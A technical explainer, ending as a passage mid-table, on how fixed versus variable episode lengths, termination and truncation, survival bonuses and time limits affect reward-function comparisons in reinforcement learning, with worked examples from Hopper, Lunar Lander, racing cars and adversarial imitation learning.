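# Fixed-horizon and variable-length episodes in reinforcement learning: how the horizon affects comparisons of reward functions

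## How episode length enters the return

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, guided by a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to events, and it may be written by an engineer or learned from human judgements or demonstrations. Most comparisons of reward functions for the same task use the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one run of the agent, or episode. The return therefore depends on how many rewards are added up. If some episodes end early, because a robot falls or reaches its goal, then two reward functions that differ only by a constant at each step can rank the same episodes in opposite orders, and training on them can produce opposite behaviour.

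### States, rewards and returns

At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (for example, the angles of a robot's joints) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to its next state and the agent receives a reward. The reward function $r(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state.

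One run from a start state to an end is an episode, and the record of states and actions along the way is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory with $T$ steps is the sum

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and when $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much. Discounting also keeps the return finite when an episode never ends. A task that gives a reward of +1 at every step forever has an infinite plain sum, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

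The horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which rewards are summed. A fixed horizon is the same in every episode whatever the agent does, while a variable horizon depends on what happens during the episode. Designers often want this dependence. In a standard exercise, the agent receives a reward of +1 for every step in which a cart keeps a pole upright, so the return is the number of steps until the pole falls. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the return is minus the number of steps taken to reach the exit. The per-step reward doesn't distinguish between states in either task. Its sign and the rule for ending the episode lead the agent to prolong the episode in the first task and shorten it in the second.

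### How an episode ends

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source library that succeeded OpenAI Gym as a common interface for reinforcement learning environments. The library distinguishes two kinds of episode ending that Gym did not clearly separate. An episode terminates when it reaches a state that ends the task, such as success or failure, after which the agent can earn no more reward. An episode is truncated when it reaches a set limit on the number of steps, even though it could have continued.

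The distinction between termination and truncation matters because most training algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards. An algorithm bootstraps when it uses its estimate for the next state in place of rewards the agent has not yet observed. The value after a termination is zero, but after a truncation the algorithm should use its estimate for the state the agent was in when time ran out, since the agent could have kept collecting reward. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents GPU routines for these computations, applies the same rule. It notes that when a program stores episodes end to end in memory, the value after a truncated step belongs to the next episode, so the program has to get the continuation value from elsewhere. Software can also wrongly treat time limits as terminations, an error that *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*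 (2017) examined in simulated walking robots and other tasks.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the car may cross the line on a path that would put it into the wall a second later, because nothing after the finish affects its return. If the finish only truncates the episode, training also counts the reward the car could still have received, so it learns to drive as though the race continued. This is safer, but the car receives somewhat less reward within the laps that count.

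One notation can cover both kinds of task if we treat termination as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. The return is then the same whether the sum stops at $T$ or continues forever. This is only a notational convenience when there is one reward function, but when comparing two, the zero reward after termination becomes an assumption, and the example below depends on it.

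*On the Convergence of Monte Carlo UCB for Random-Length Episodic MDPs* (2022) contrasts episodes of random length with finite-horizon problems, in which rewards accumulate up to a set time whether or not the process has terminated by then. This difference affects both the return and the choice of action, since with a finite horizon the best action typically depends on the time left as well as on the state. For example, a football team with a lead may play more defensively when little time remains.

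### Three ways to compare reward functions

One way to compare two reward functions is to rank a set of trajectories by their return under each function and see whether the rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It is mainly meant for checking a reward function against a person's preferences, but the formula works equally well for two reward functions. The score is based on the number of concordant pairs of trajectories, $P$, which both rankings order the same way, and discordant pairs, $Q$, which they order differently. Without ties, it is $(P - Q)/(P + Q)$, which ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For tasks with an end, their definition of return sums rewards over the length of the trajectory, so length directly affects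 the score.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with the environment's own reward in three simulated-body tasks. Its method, R4, scored 0.72 on walking and 0.63 on making a humanoid stand, the best of five methods on both, but only 0.60 on running, where an older method reached 0.88. The paper also makes a looser version of this comparison by plotting undiscounted returns under the learned reward against undiscounted returns under the environment's reward.

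A second way to compare reward functions is to train a policy on each and look at how the policies behave. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where a rollout is an episode produced by a trained policy. In benchmarks, where the true reward is known, researchers can use it to score the policy. The method takes a lot of computation, and a good reward function looks bad when training fails to optimise it. A bad one can also look good. For example, suppose the user ranks state x above y above z, but the learned reward ranks x above z above y. The agent goes to x either way, so the mistake stays hidden until x becomes unreachable.

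A single study can compare reward functions both by ranking and by training. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land between two flags. All of them saw the returns that their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and counted how often the craft touched down on the pad, over 125 rollouts per function. The average success rate was 0.63 with the coefficient and 0.20 without it, though these figures are rough because the groups had only six and five people and the standard errors were near 0.2. In the rollout method, episode length can enter through the returns that the policy learns from, and again through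 the final score if the evaluator scores the policy by its return. Scoring by success rate, as this study did, avoids the second effect.

Gleave and colleagues propose a third method, which computes a distance directly from the two reward functions on a sample of transitions, without any training. The calculation uses no episodes, and the horizon affects it only through the method's assumptions.

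### What a constant does to a return

Let $r'$ be a reward function that pays $c$ more than $r$ on every step. Over an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, the constant arrives $T$ times:

$$G' = G + cT .$$

With discounting, the extra amounts form a geometric series:

$$G' = G + c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = G + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} .$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the fraction approaches $T$, so the two lines agree. Now take two trajectories of lengths $T_1$ and $T_2$. Without discounting, the gap between their returns changes from $G_1 - G_2$ to

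$$G_1' - G_2' = (G_1 - G_2) + c\,(T_1 - T_2) .$$

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference between two episodes' returns if the episodes have the same length. If their lengths differ, it changes that difference by the constant times the difference in length $T$. With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, the same holds with $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $T$.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain how adding a constant to every reward affects optimal policies when returns are undiscounted. If all trajectories from any given state have the same length, the shift leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Fixed-horizon tasks meet this condition, as do continuing tasks, which never end. If trajectories from some state can end after different numbers of steps, the shift can change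 which policies are optimal. In their example, a small grid world gives a reward of −1 for each step on the way to a goal. If that reward is changed to +1, or to any other positive number, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

Gleave and colleagues write that constant shifts never change the set of optimal policies, but they assume a discounted task with an infinite horizon. In that setting $\gamma^T$ goes to zero, so every trajectory gains the same $c/(1-\gamma)$. The invariance results that Muslimani and colleagues prove for the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also assume an infinite horizon. According to one of these results, a ranking stays the same if all expected returns change by a common positive factor plus a common constant. Adding $c$ to each reward produces a common constant when no episode ends, but when episodes end at different times, the constant depends on the episode's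 length.

If the shorter of two trajectories has the higher return, the shift reverses their ranking once $c$ exceeds the gap in returns divided by the gap in lengths. This threshold can be large. Knox and colleagues also built a delivery game in which a vehicle receives 50 for reaching its destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 for each ordinary step on a plain road. A delivery in 3 steps returns 48 and a collision on the 8th step returns −57. The returns differ by 105 and the lengths by 5 steps, so the shift must exceed 21 to rank the collision above the delivery.

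Adding only 2 to each of the same rewards gives every ordinary step a reward of +1. Reaching the destination still beats hitting the sheep in this pair of trajectories, so a ranking test shows perfect agreement. But each step of delay now adds to the total, and the best policy is to drive around for as long as the episode allows. The ranking test doesn't detect this because it covers only the trajectories in the sample, while training also searches through all the others, including long and pointless ones.

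### Three steps or eight

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse the ranking of two trajectories of different lengths. Suppose reward function A gives −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal, which ends the episode. Reward function B is A + 2, so it gives +1 for every step. One trajectory reaches the goal in 3 steps and another in 8. Their returns under A are −3 and −8, so the shorter trajectory ranks higher. Under B the returns are +3 and +8, and the longer one ranks higher. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between A and B on this pair is −1, the score for complete disagreement.

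Discounting doesn't remove the effect of episode length. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are about −2.7 and −5.7 under A, and about 2.7 and 5.7 under B.

If both trajectories have a horizon of 10, the agent that arrives after 3 steps spends the other 7 in the absorbing state, and the one that arrives after 8 spends 2 there. Suppose A gives a reward of 0 for each step in that state. B is A + 2 everywhere, so it gives 2. Under B, the quick trajectory then returns 3 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 17, and the slow one returns 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 12. Both returns are 2 × 10 = 20 higher than under A because the trajectories have the same length, so A and B rank them the same way. Under B, the agent receives 1 per step while it travels and 2 per step once it has arrived, so arriving earlier increases its return.

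The result depends on whether the reward function or the experimenter sets the rewards for steps after the episode ends. If an experimenter extends both trajectories to 10 steps but gives the added steps zero reward under both functions, as is usual for absorbing states, the returns under B are again 3 and 8.

| Steps after the goal | A: quick, slow | B: quick, slow | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
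| Not counted | −3, −8 | 3, 8 | No |
| Horizon of 10, A pays 0 and B pays 2 | −3, −8 | 17, 12 | Yes |
| Horizon of 10, zeros under both | −3, −8 | 3, 8 | No |

Even when episodes have the same nominal length, the shift cancels only if each reward function also assigns its own rewards to the time steps after the episode ends.

The row of the table that gives the true relation between A and B depends on the environment where the agent will train. If the environment stops at the goal and gives no reward afterwards, training on A and B leads to opposite behavior, as the reversed ranking indicates. If the environment always runs for 10 steps and both functions' rewards count at every step, A and B lead to the same behavior, and a comparison that cut the trajectories at the goal would wrongly suggest a conflict. Comparing reward functions under one rule and training under the other is therefore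 dangerous. For example, someone who sees A and B agree over a fixed horizon, then trains on B in an environment that ends at the goal, gets an agent that avoids the goal.

Zeros after the end of an episode are useful when the reward function is still to be learned. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learned function whose overall level is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how well it fits the data. When horizons vary, this arbitrary level can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to turn the task into a continuing one, where the absorbing state transitions to itself forever with a reward of 0. This fixes the level, because the absorbing state's reward must stay at 0 and a constant can no longer be added everywhere. Adding 2 only to the steps before the end creates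 a different task, which the data may be able to rule out.

### When success ends the episode

Discounting can make length matter even where no one has added a constant. Take a task that pays 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and let success end the episode. Without discounting, a success on step 10 and a success on step 1,000 are worth the same. With discounting, a success at time $T$ is worth $\gamma^T$, which shrinks as $T$ grows, so the return favours speed. (If the clock starts at 1 rather than 0 the exponent is $T-1$. That changes no ranking.)

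*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies games with several learning agents, each with a goal written as a logical formula, such as reaching a target without ever colliding. An agent receives its reward at the end of the episode, 1 if the formula holds and 0 if not, and training aims to maximise the probability of success. The paper states as a proposition that maximising the expected discounted return is a different problem if episodes can end early. That return is an average over all episodes in which a success counts as $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the episode ends, and a failure counts as 0.

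The two aims can conflict badly. Suppose a fast policy succeeds in 60% of episodes, always at time 10, and a slow one succeeds in 95%, always at time 100. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fast policy has an expected return of about 0.54 and the slow one about 0.35. Training on the discounted return would therefore select the fast policy despite its lower success rate.

Adalat and colleagues also show that discounting does not change how policies rank by probability of success if every episode runs to the same time $H$ and the reward arrives then. The expected return is then $\gamma^H$ times the probability of success, and $\gamma^H$ is the same for every policy. In the example, with all payments at time 100, the careful policy's expected return stays at 0.35 and the hasty policy's drops to 0.22. Setting $\gamma = 1$ also preserves the ranking, even when episodes end early. For discounted returns with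 early endings, the paper shows that the expected return is at most $\xi$ below the success probability if $\gamma$ is at least $(1-\xi)^{1/H}$. For episodes of up to 100 steps and a tolerated error of 0.01, this gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.9999. With the common choice of 0.99, the error can be as large as 0.63 over the same span.

Whether the preference for speed is a fault depends on the task. A delivery robot should probably hurry, and a discount is a simple way to encourage that. A surgeon's assistant should not give up a third of its successes to finish sooner. As with A and B, a fixed horizon is not enough by itself. It removes the preference in the theorem because the reward comes only at the last step. If the agent instead receives its reward of 1 at the moment of success and then zeros until time $H$, the success is still worth $\gamma^T$, even though the episode runs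 its full length.

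## Walking robots: episodes that end with a fall or at a time limit

When a walking robot's episode ends early, the robot has usually fallen over, whereas an early end in a maze means the agent has found the exit. Many simulated walking tasks end the episode when the robot falls, and nearly all also have a time limit. Both rules affect what an agent learns from the reward, even though neither appears in the reward formula.

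### Hopper's reward and its fall rule

Hopper is a simulated figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and its task is to hop forward. The agent sets the torque at three joints. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page for the version in the Gymnasium library, gives the default reward for each step on which Hopper has not fallen. It amounts to

$$r = 1 + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2 .$$

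The 1 is a bonus for staying "healthy", which mostly means upright. The middle term is the forward speed in metres per second, where $\Delta x$ is the distance the torso moved and $\Delta t$ is 0.008 seconds. The last term is a penalty for effort, which never exceeds 0.003 because each of the three components of the action $a$ lies between −1 and 1.

The episode terminates if the torso drops to 0.7 metres or lower (it starts at 1.25) or tilts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or more in either direction. It also terminates if the absolute value of any other position or velocity reaches 100, which catches simulations that have gone wrong. Otherwise, the environment truncates the episode after 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds of simulated time.

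A Hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps has a return of about 1,000. Each metre of forward travel adds 125 to the return at any speed (1 divided by 0.008), so standing still for a whole episode adds as much to the return as travelling 8 metres. A Hopper that runs at 2.8 metres per second and falls after 263 steps, having covered almost 6 metres, also has a return of about 1,000. The page lists a reward threshold of 3,800, which requires an average of 2.8 metres per second over a full episode without a fall.

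Scores from different versions of Hopper are not directly comparable. Version 1 raised the limit to 1,000 steps for the robot tasks. Before version 5, a bug also gave the healthy bonus on unhealthy steps, which adds at most one point to an episode that ends with a fall. If users turn off the rule that ends an episode after a fall, every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps.

### What a fall costs

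The formula contains no charge for falling. What Hopper loses is the reward it would have collected afterwards. If it would have gone on earning $\bar r$ per step, the loss at a discount factor of 0.99 is

$$ \frac{\bar r}{1-0.99} = 100\,\bar r .$$

A Hopper that falls while standing still loses 100 in discounted future reward, and one that falls while travelling at 2.8 metres per second loses 380. If the task really stops at the time limit, the loss shrinks as the limit approaches. With 100 steps left, the standing Hopper loses about 63.

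Termination therefore acts as a hidden penalty whose size nobody chose directly. The penalty depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, a fall can forfeit up to 1,000 times the per-step reward. The penalty also grows during training, because a fall forfeits more future reward under a better policy. It depends on the overall level of the reward as well, since adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward raises the penalty by up to $100c$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

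The constant can also reverse the incentive to stay up. If we subtract 1 from the reward at every step, a standing Hopper loses nothing by falling. If we subtract 2, it gets −1 for every further step it stands, so it does best to fall as soon as possible. A survival bias is a push towards longer episodes that comes only from positive rewards, and a termination bias is a push towards shorter ones that comes only from negative rewards. Neither requires the reward to contain any information about walking. In principle, even the output of an untrained network, used as the reward, would encourage Hopper to stay up as long as it was always positive.

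### Survival bonuses that are too small or too large

The designers of walking tasks use survival bias deliberately. The +1 in Hopper's reward is a survival bonus, and its size affects how behaviours compare. Suppose one policy throws the body forward at 1.5 metres per second and falls after 60 steps, another stands still, and a third hops at 2.8 metres per second for the whole episode. Their undiscounted returns, leaving out the small penalty for effort, are as follows.

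| Behaviour | Steps | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge and fall | 60 | 90 | 150 | 390 |
| Stand still | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hop | 1,000 | 2,800 | 3,800 | 7,800 |

Standing and hopping last equally long, so the bonus adds the same amount to both and hopping stays 2,800 ahead. The lunge beats standing when there is no bonus, but because it is short, it loses badly with a bonus of 1.

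Training usually uses discounted returns, which can change which behaviour ranks higher. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a bonus of 1, the lunge returns about 113 and standing returns 100, so an agent in training can favour the lunge even though standing has a far higher undiscounted score on the benchmark. With a bonus of 5, the lunge returns about 294 and standing returns about 500, so standing ranks higher on both measures.

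Since hopping wins in every column, a large bonus may look harmless. The difficulty is that an agent has to learn to hop, and while it learns it often falls. Let $b$ be the bonus, $v$ the forward speed while hopping, and $p$ the chance of a fall on each step. The value of hopping is then $(b+v)/(1-\gamma(1-p))$ and the value of standing is $b/(1-\gamma)$. Hopping is better only if

$$p < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,v}{\gamma\, b} .$$

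For a beginner that hops at 1 metre per second, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a bonus of 1, this means falling less than once in 99 steps on average. With a bonus of 5, it has to fall less than once in 495 steps for hopping to have a higher return than standing. A beginner that falls once every 200 steps would keep hopping with a bonus of 1 but stop with a bonus of 5, although both reward functions have the same best policy. Without a bonus, even a hop that ends in an immediate fall is better than standing.

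In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained agents with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a two-legged robot similar to Hopper but run in a different physics simulator. They repeated each experiment ten times and scored all the policies without the bonus so that the results were comparable. The default bonus of 1 did significantly better than either alternative. Agents without a bonus tended to fall forward and rarely discovered a basic gait, while agents with a bonus of 5 learned to balance but never took a step. These results match the prediction from the Hopper arithmetic, though the test covers only one body and one learning algorithm, TD3.

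The three researchers conclude that a survival bonus is necessary for learning to walk, but they also cite two 2018 papers, by Henderson and colleagues and by Mania, Guy and Recht, as evidence that the bonus can trap some algorithms in a local optimum. A local optimum is a policy that any small change makes worse, even though better policies exist. Mania, Guy and Recht used random search, which tries random changes to a policy and keeps moving in the directions that raise the return. This method can easily get stuck on a Hopper that stands still, because standing already returns 1,000 and most changes that get it moving also make it fall within a few dozen steps. Subtracting the bonus from the training reward removes this trap, because standing then returns 0 and any forward movement is an improvement, but a lunge then counts as progress too. Whether a bonus helps therefore depends partly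 on how the algorithm searches.

Whether an agent gets stuck standing still also depends on how it controls the body. Reda and colleagues compared direct control of the torques with control through target angles, where the agent outputs the angles and a simple controller moves the joints towards them. With target angles, an agent can stand by giving the same output on every step, and the survival bonus rewards it for doing so. Walker2D got stuck in this way more than the other bodies. To remedy this, the researchers trained it from a wider range of starting poses for its first 180,000 interactions, then switched to the usual, almost fixed pose. Under torque control, agents trained and tested on the wider range scored only slightly lower than those using the usual start (2,359 compared with 2,459).

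### What happens at the time limit

The Hopper environment ends an episode after 1,000 steps, regardless of how well the robot is moving. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two reasons for such a limit. Sometimes it is part of the task, and the agent should do as well as it can within the time. More often the task has no natural end, and the limit is there only to restart the agent frequently so that it sees a variety of situations.

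The two cases need different training targets. The target $y$ is the number towards which the algorithm moves its value estimate $\hat v(s)$, given the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. If the limit counts as an end, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a fall or at the time limit} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the task goes on after the limit, the algorithm should bootstrap there as well:

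$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a fall} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.} \end{cases}$$

The rule without bootstrapping is correct for a task that actually ends, but only if the agent can observe how much time is left. Otherwise it produces contradictory targets. Take again the Hopper that stands in one pose and earns 1 per step. The target for that pose should be about 100 on nearly every step, but it is 1 on the last. An agent that can't observe the time left can't tell these steps apart, so it learns an average. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the estimate settles at about 91, as if each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the task. With a limit of 300 steps, it settles at about 75.

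The apparent chance that an episode will end in a given state also changes with the policy. For example, an episode reaches its time limit in the starting state if the agent stays there throughout, but never if the agent always moves away.

These errors also let a constant shift in reward affect training when it should make no difference. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding 5 to each reward raises every policy's undiscounted return by 5,000. But the gap between the two targets at the time limit, $\gamma\,\hat v(s')$, grows by about 500 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically can therefore differ in how badly a mishandled time limit disrupts training. In a comparison by the rollout method, this would appear as a difference between the rewards.

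#### Two goals and three steps

The Imperial College researchers demonstrated the effect in a small grid with two goals. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right corner, 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner, -1 for each move and 0 for staying put. Each episode starts in a random cell and lasts at most three steps. The researchers trained three agents with the same basic algorithm, tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value for each action in each cell.

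An agent that was given the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for three-step episodes. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit always headed for the goal with a reward of 50, which is the best policy without a limit. The standard agent, which was not given the remaining time and did not bootstrap at the limit, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to reach it, which is wrong both for three-step episodes and for the task without a limit.

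The mistake comes from values that leak to cells out of reach. A cell next to the better goal has a value of 49, the 50 for arriving minus 1 for the move. For a cell further away, the agent is on its last step a third of the time and bootstraps in the remaining two thirds, so the value of heading for the goal is

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\bigl(-1 + 0.99\,v(s')\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) .$$

This gives values of about 31 at two steps from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. But an agent four steps away can't reach the goal in three moves, so trying only lowers its return by 3. The learned value also falls by a third or more with every step of distance, so a nearby reward of 20 can outweigh a distant reward of 50. With bootstrapping at the time limit, each extra step lowers the value only by the move penalty and a 1% discount.

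All three agents had the same reward function and the same three-step episodes. The fault was in how the standard agent handled the time limit, but someone who judged the reward function by that agent's behaviour might conclude that it gave too little weight to the larger prize.

#### Hopper with a 300-step limit

The same researchers trained Hopper in 300-step episodes using PPO, a widely used algorithm that estimates state values with a neural network. When they gave the agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop forward and then throw itself ahead just before time ran out. The researchers call this a "photo finish". The leap adds distance, and the episode ends before the fall can reduce the reward. This is a correct solution to the 300-step task, but it is useless as a way of walking because the robot would be on the ground a moment later.

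Agents that could not observe the time left did not learn the leap. Without discounting, their training became very unstable, and Hopper learned to stay actively in place and collect the survival bonus. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from the same standing pose can be anything from 1 to 300, depending on the time left, so the targets for that pose conflict much more than at $\gamma = 0.99$. Across 19 simulated control tasks, standard PPO often kept pace with the time-aware version at first and then levelled off. The error from ignoring the time limit grows as agents improve, because they fall less and reach the limit more often.

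For the task without a natural end, the researchers trained Hopper and Walker2D in 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped at the limit clearly outperformed standard agents, including those trained with the full 1,000 steps. With bootstrapping, Hopper learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or more than two hours, even when its training episodes lasted only 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds.

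Reda and colleagues later found the same improvement with TD3. It was largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the time limit. HalfCheetah has no fall rule, so its episodes all have the same length, but an algorithm that treats the time limit as a true ending still learns from wrong targets.

When rewards are negative, a mishandled time limit has the opposite effect. The Imperial College researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it finds a goal in a grid, with a limit of 200 steps. If the time limit is treated as a true end, the agent learns as if running out of time stops the penalties, so it underestimates the penalty for wandering. In the earlier experiment, learning became much worse as the agent's store of past experience grew. With bootstrapping at the limit, learning was faster and the size of the store made almost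 no difference. The researchers attribute the earlier result to old records misrepresenting the current risk of a timeout, because the states in which time runs out change with the agent's behaviour.

### From one flag to two

An algorithm can choose the right target only if the environment reports why an episode ended. OpenAI Gym, which these experiments used, returned a single "done" flag after each step, which was true both when Hopper fell and when it reached step 1,000. Gym applied the time limit by default through wrapper code around each environment, and the Imperial College researchers had to remove that wrapper and modify PPO before they could bootstrap at the limit.

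Gymnasium replaced the "done" flag with "terminated", which a fall sets, and "truncated", which the time limit sets. A default wrapper still applies the time limit. Towers and colleagues point out that the usual mathematical description of an environment lists states, actions, transitions, rewards and observations, but does not include a function that decides whether a state is terminal. Library authors added that function for practical reasons. The rule for ending an episode is in a different part of the code from the reward formula, so two teams can publish the same formula and train on different tasks.

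The two flags make correct handling possible, but programmers still have to decide which one applies. This is easy when the robot falls or reaches the time limit, but harder when a person stops the robot or when it crashes and then continues.

### Stops and crashes that do not end the task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. Training starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. The agent then receives a reward of −1 whenever the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise, and another term in the objective keeps the new policy close to the original. A well-trained policy replaced the human supervisor in the experiments.

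In one test on Lunar Lander, the researchers set the reward for interventions to 0 as well. The only remaining aim was to stay close to the original policy, so training should have left that policy unchanged. But the program recorded each stop as a termination, and the agent learned to avoid being stopped. Its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues attribute this to the rewards that a stopped agent can no longer collect, because the objective still gives credit at each step for things other than interventions.

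Their remedy is to record the stop as a truncation. If $e$ is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, the target at a stop changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$. The agent is still penalized by 1 for the intervention, but it no longer loses all future reward. With this change, their method succeeded in about 99% of evaluations in the standard Lunar Lander setting. The collapse was observed in only one game, with a simulated supervisor, but the test isolates the cause unusually well because the reward for interventions was zero throughout.

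Truncation does not fix a reward that specifies too little of the task. When the supervisor objected only to fast descents near the ground, agents trained purely to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground, much as Hopper stands still to avoid a fall. Truncation also does not recover the experience lost when an episode stops early. The full method's success rate fell to 0.61 when mistaken stops interrupted 99% of otherwise successful flights, but stayed at 0.95 when the supervisor instead missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop.

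When the reward is zero, the remaining credit can come from entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Entropy-regularised algorithms, including the one in the Lunar Lander test, add entropy to the reward at every step, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to keep the agent's behaviour varied. With four actions, the entropy lies between 0 and $\ln 4$ (about 1.39). At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that never stops can collect a discounted total of up to about 14 from entropy alone. An agent whose episode terminates loses the entropy bonus from all later steps.

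Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Viability of Future Actions*, in a remark on safe control. They note that if failure ends the episode, the agent collects no more entropy, which "further penalizes failure states". They did not measure the effect, and their proofs concern the harder case in which the agent continues after a failure. The usual notation represents termination as an absorbing state with zero reward, which ends the sum of rewards but not the sum of entropies unless someone adds a rule for that. Two programs with identical rewards can therefore penalize the same failure differently. With continuous actions, such as Hopper's torques, the usual measure of entropy can be negative, and termination could then even be advantageous.

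A crash that the agent can recover from raises a similar problem. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained one-tenth-scale racing cars that reverse away from the wall after a collision and carry on by themselves. The reward already contains a penalty for collisions, proportional to speed. Earlier methods also treat each collision as a termination, and Honda and his co-authors call the result a "hidden collision penalty". If $G$ is the discounted return from the moment the car is driving again, and the recovery takes $n$ steps, the losses at the collision beyond the written penalty are

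$$\text{with termination: } G \qquad\qquad \text{with the actual delay: } (1-\gamma^{n})\,G .$$

In their simulation, an average recovery took 38 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay should therefore reduce the later return by about 32%, while termination removes all of it. Both losses are smaller by the same factor when measured from some steps before the collision. Termination overstates the damage more when recovery is quicker.

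Honda and colleagues compared three ways of handling the collision on simulated tracks. On the smallest track, agents that treated it as a termination had an average return of 53 and crashed in 70% of test runs. Agents that treated it as a pause, with recovery taking no time, averaged 11 and crashed in every run. The explicit penalty was their only loss from hitting a wall, and they drove too aggressively. The full ReBound method, which discounts the later return by the actual recovery time, averaged 140 and crashed in 3% of runs. ReBound did best even though test runs ended at the first collision, which matched the terminating agents' training objective more closely than its own.

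Correcting the hidden penalty was not enough to produce this result. ReBound also subtracts the average reward from every step, which keeps the value estimates from growing very large. Without that subtraction, agents that discounted by the actual recovery time had a return of only 47 on the smallest track, and did slightly or much worse than the terminating agents on all three tracks. The subtraction is a constant shift, which is harmless in ReBound because no collision ends the sum. The formula also subtracts the average for each step of recovery, so every value moves by the same $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ is now the average reward. When the researchers applied the subtraction to agents that still treated collisions as terminations, the agents crashed less often but drove slowly, with a return of 18. One would expect bolder driving, since a crash forfeits little once the average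 reward is shifted to zero, so the change in the objective can't be the whole explanation.

The benefit also varied with the learning algorithm. With SAC, a common entropy-regularised method, ReBound raised the average return on two tracks but lowered it from 257 to 187 on the third. When the car could recover and continue on a real track, it averaged 2.0 metres per second with ReBound and 1.4 with termination. This comparison used one training run per method.

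## Imitation learning: rewards whose sign decides the result

Imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of an expert instead of a reward function written by an engineer. In adversarial imitation learning, the program constructs a reward from those recordings during training. Episodes still end according to the environment's rules, so their length still affects the return, but the sign of the reward per step now depends on a detail of the reward formula. In several standard tasks, that sign alone determines whether the agent succeeds.

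### From a discriminator to a reward

Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. GAIL alternates between training two networks, a discriminator and the agent's policy. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs $D$, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the agent. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward that rises with $D$. If the agent and expert behave identically, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

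Users of GAIL usually turn $D$ into a reward with either $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, or $\log D$, which is always negative. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2017, uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$. This is the sum of the two GAIL rewards, and it changes sign at $D = 0.5$. With natural logarithms, the values are:

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
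|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
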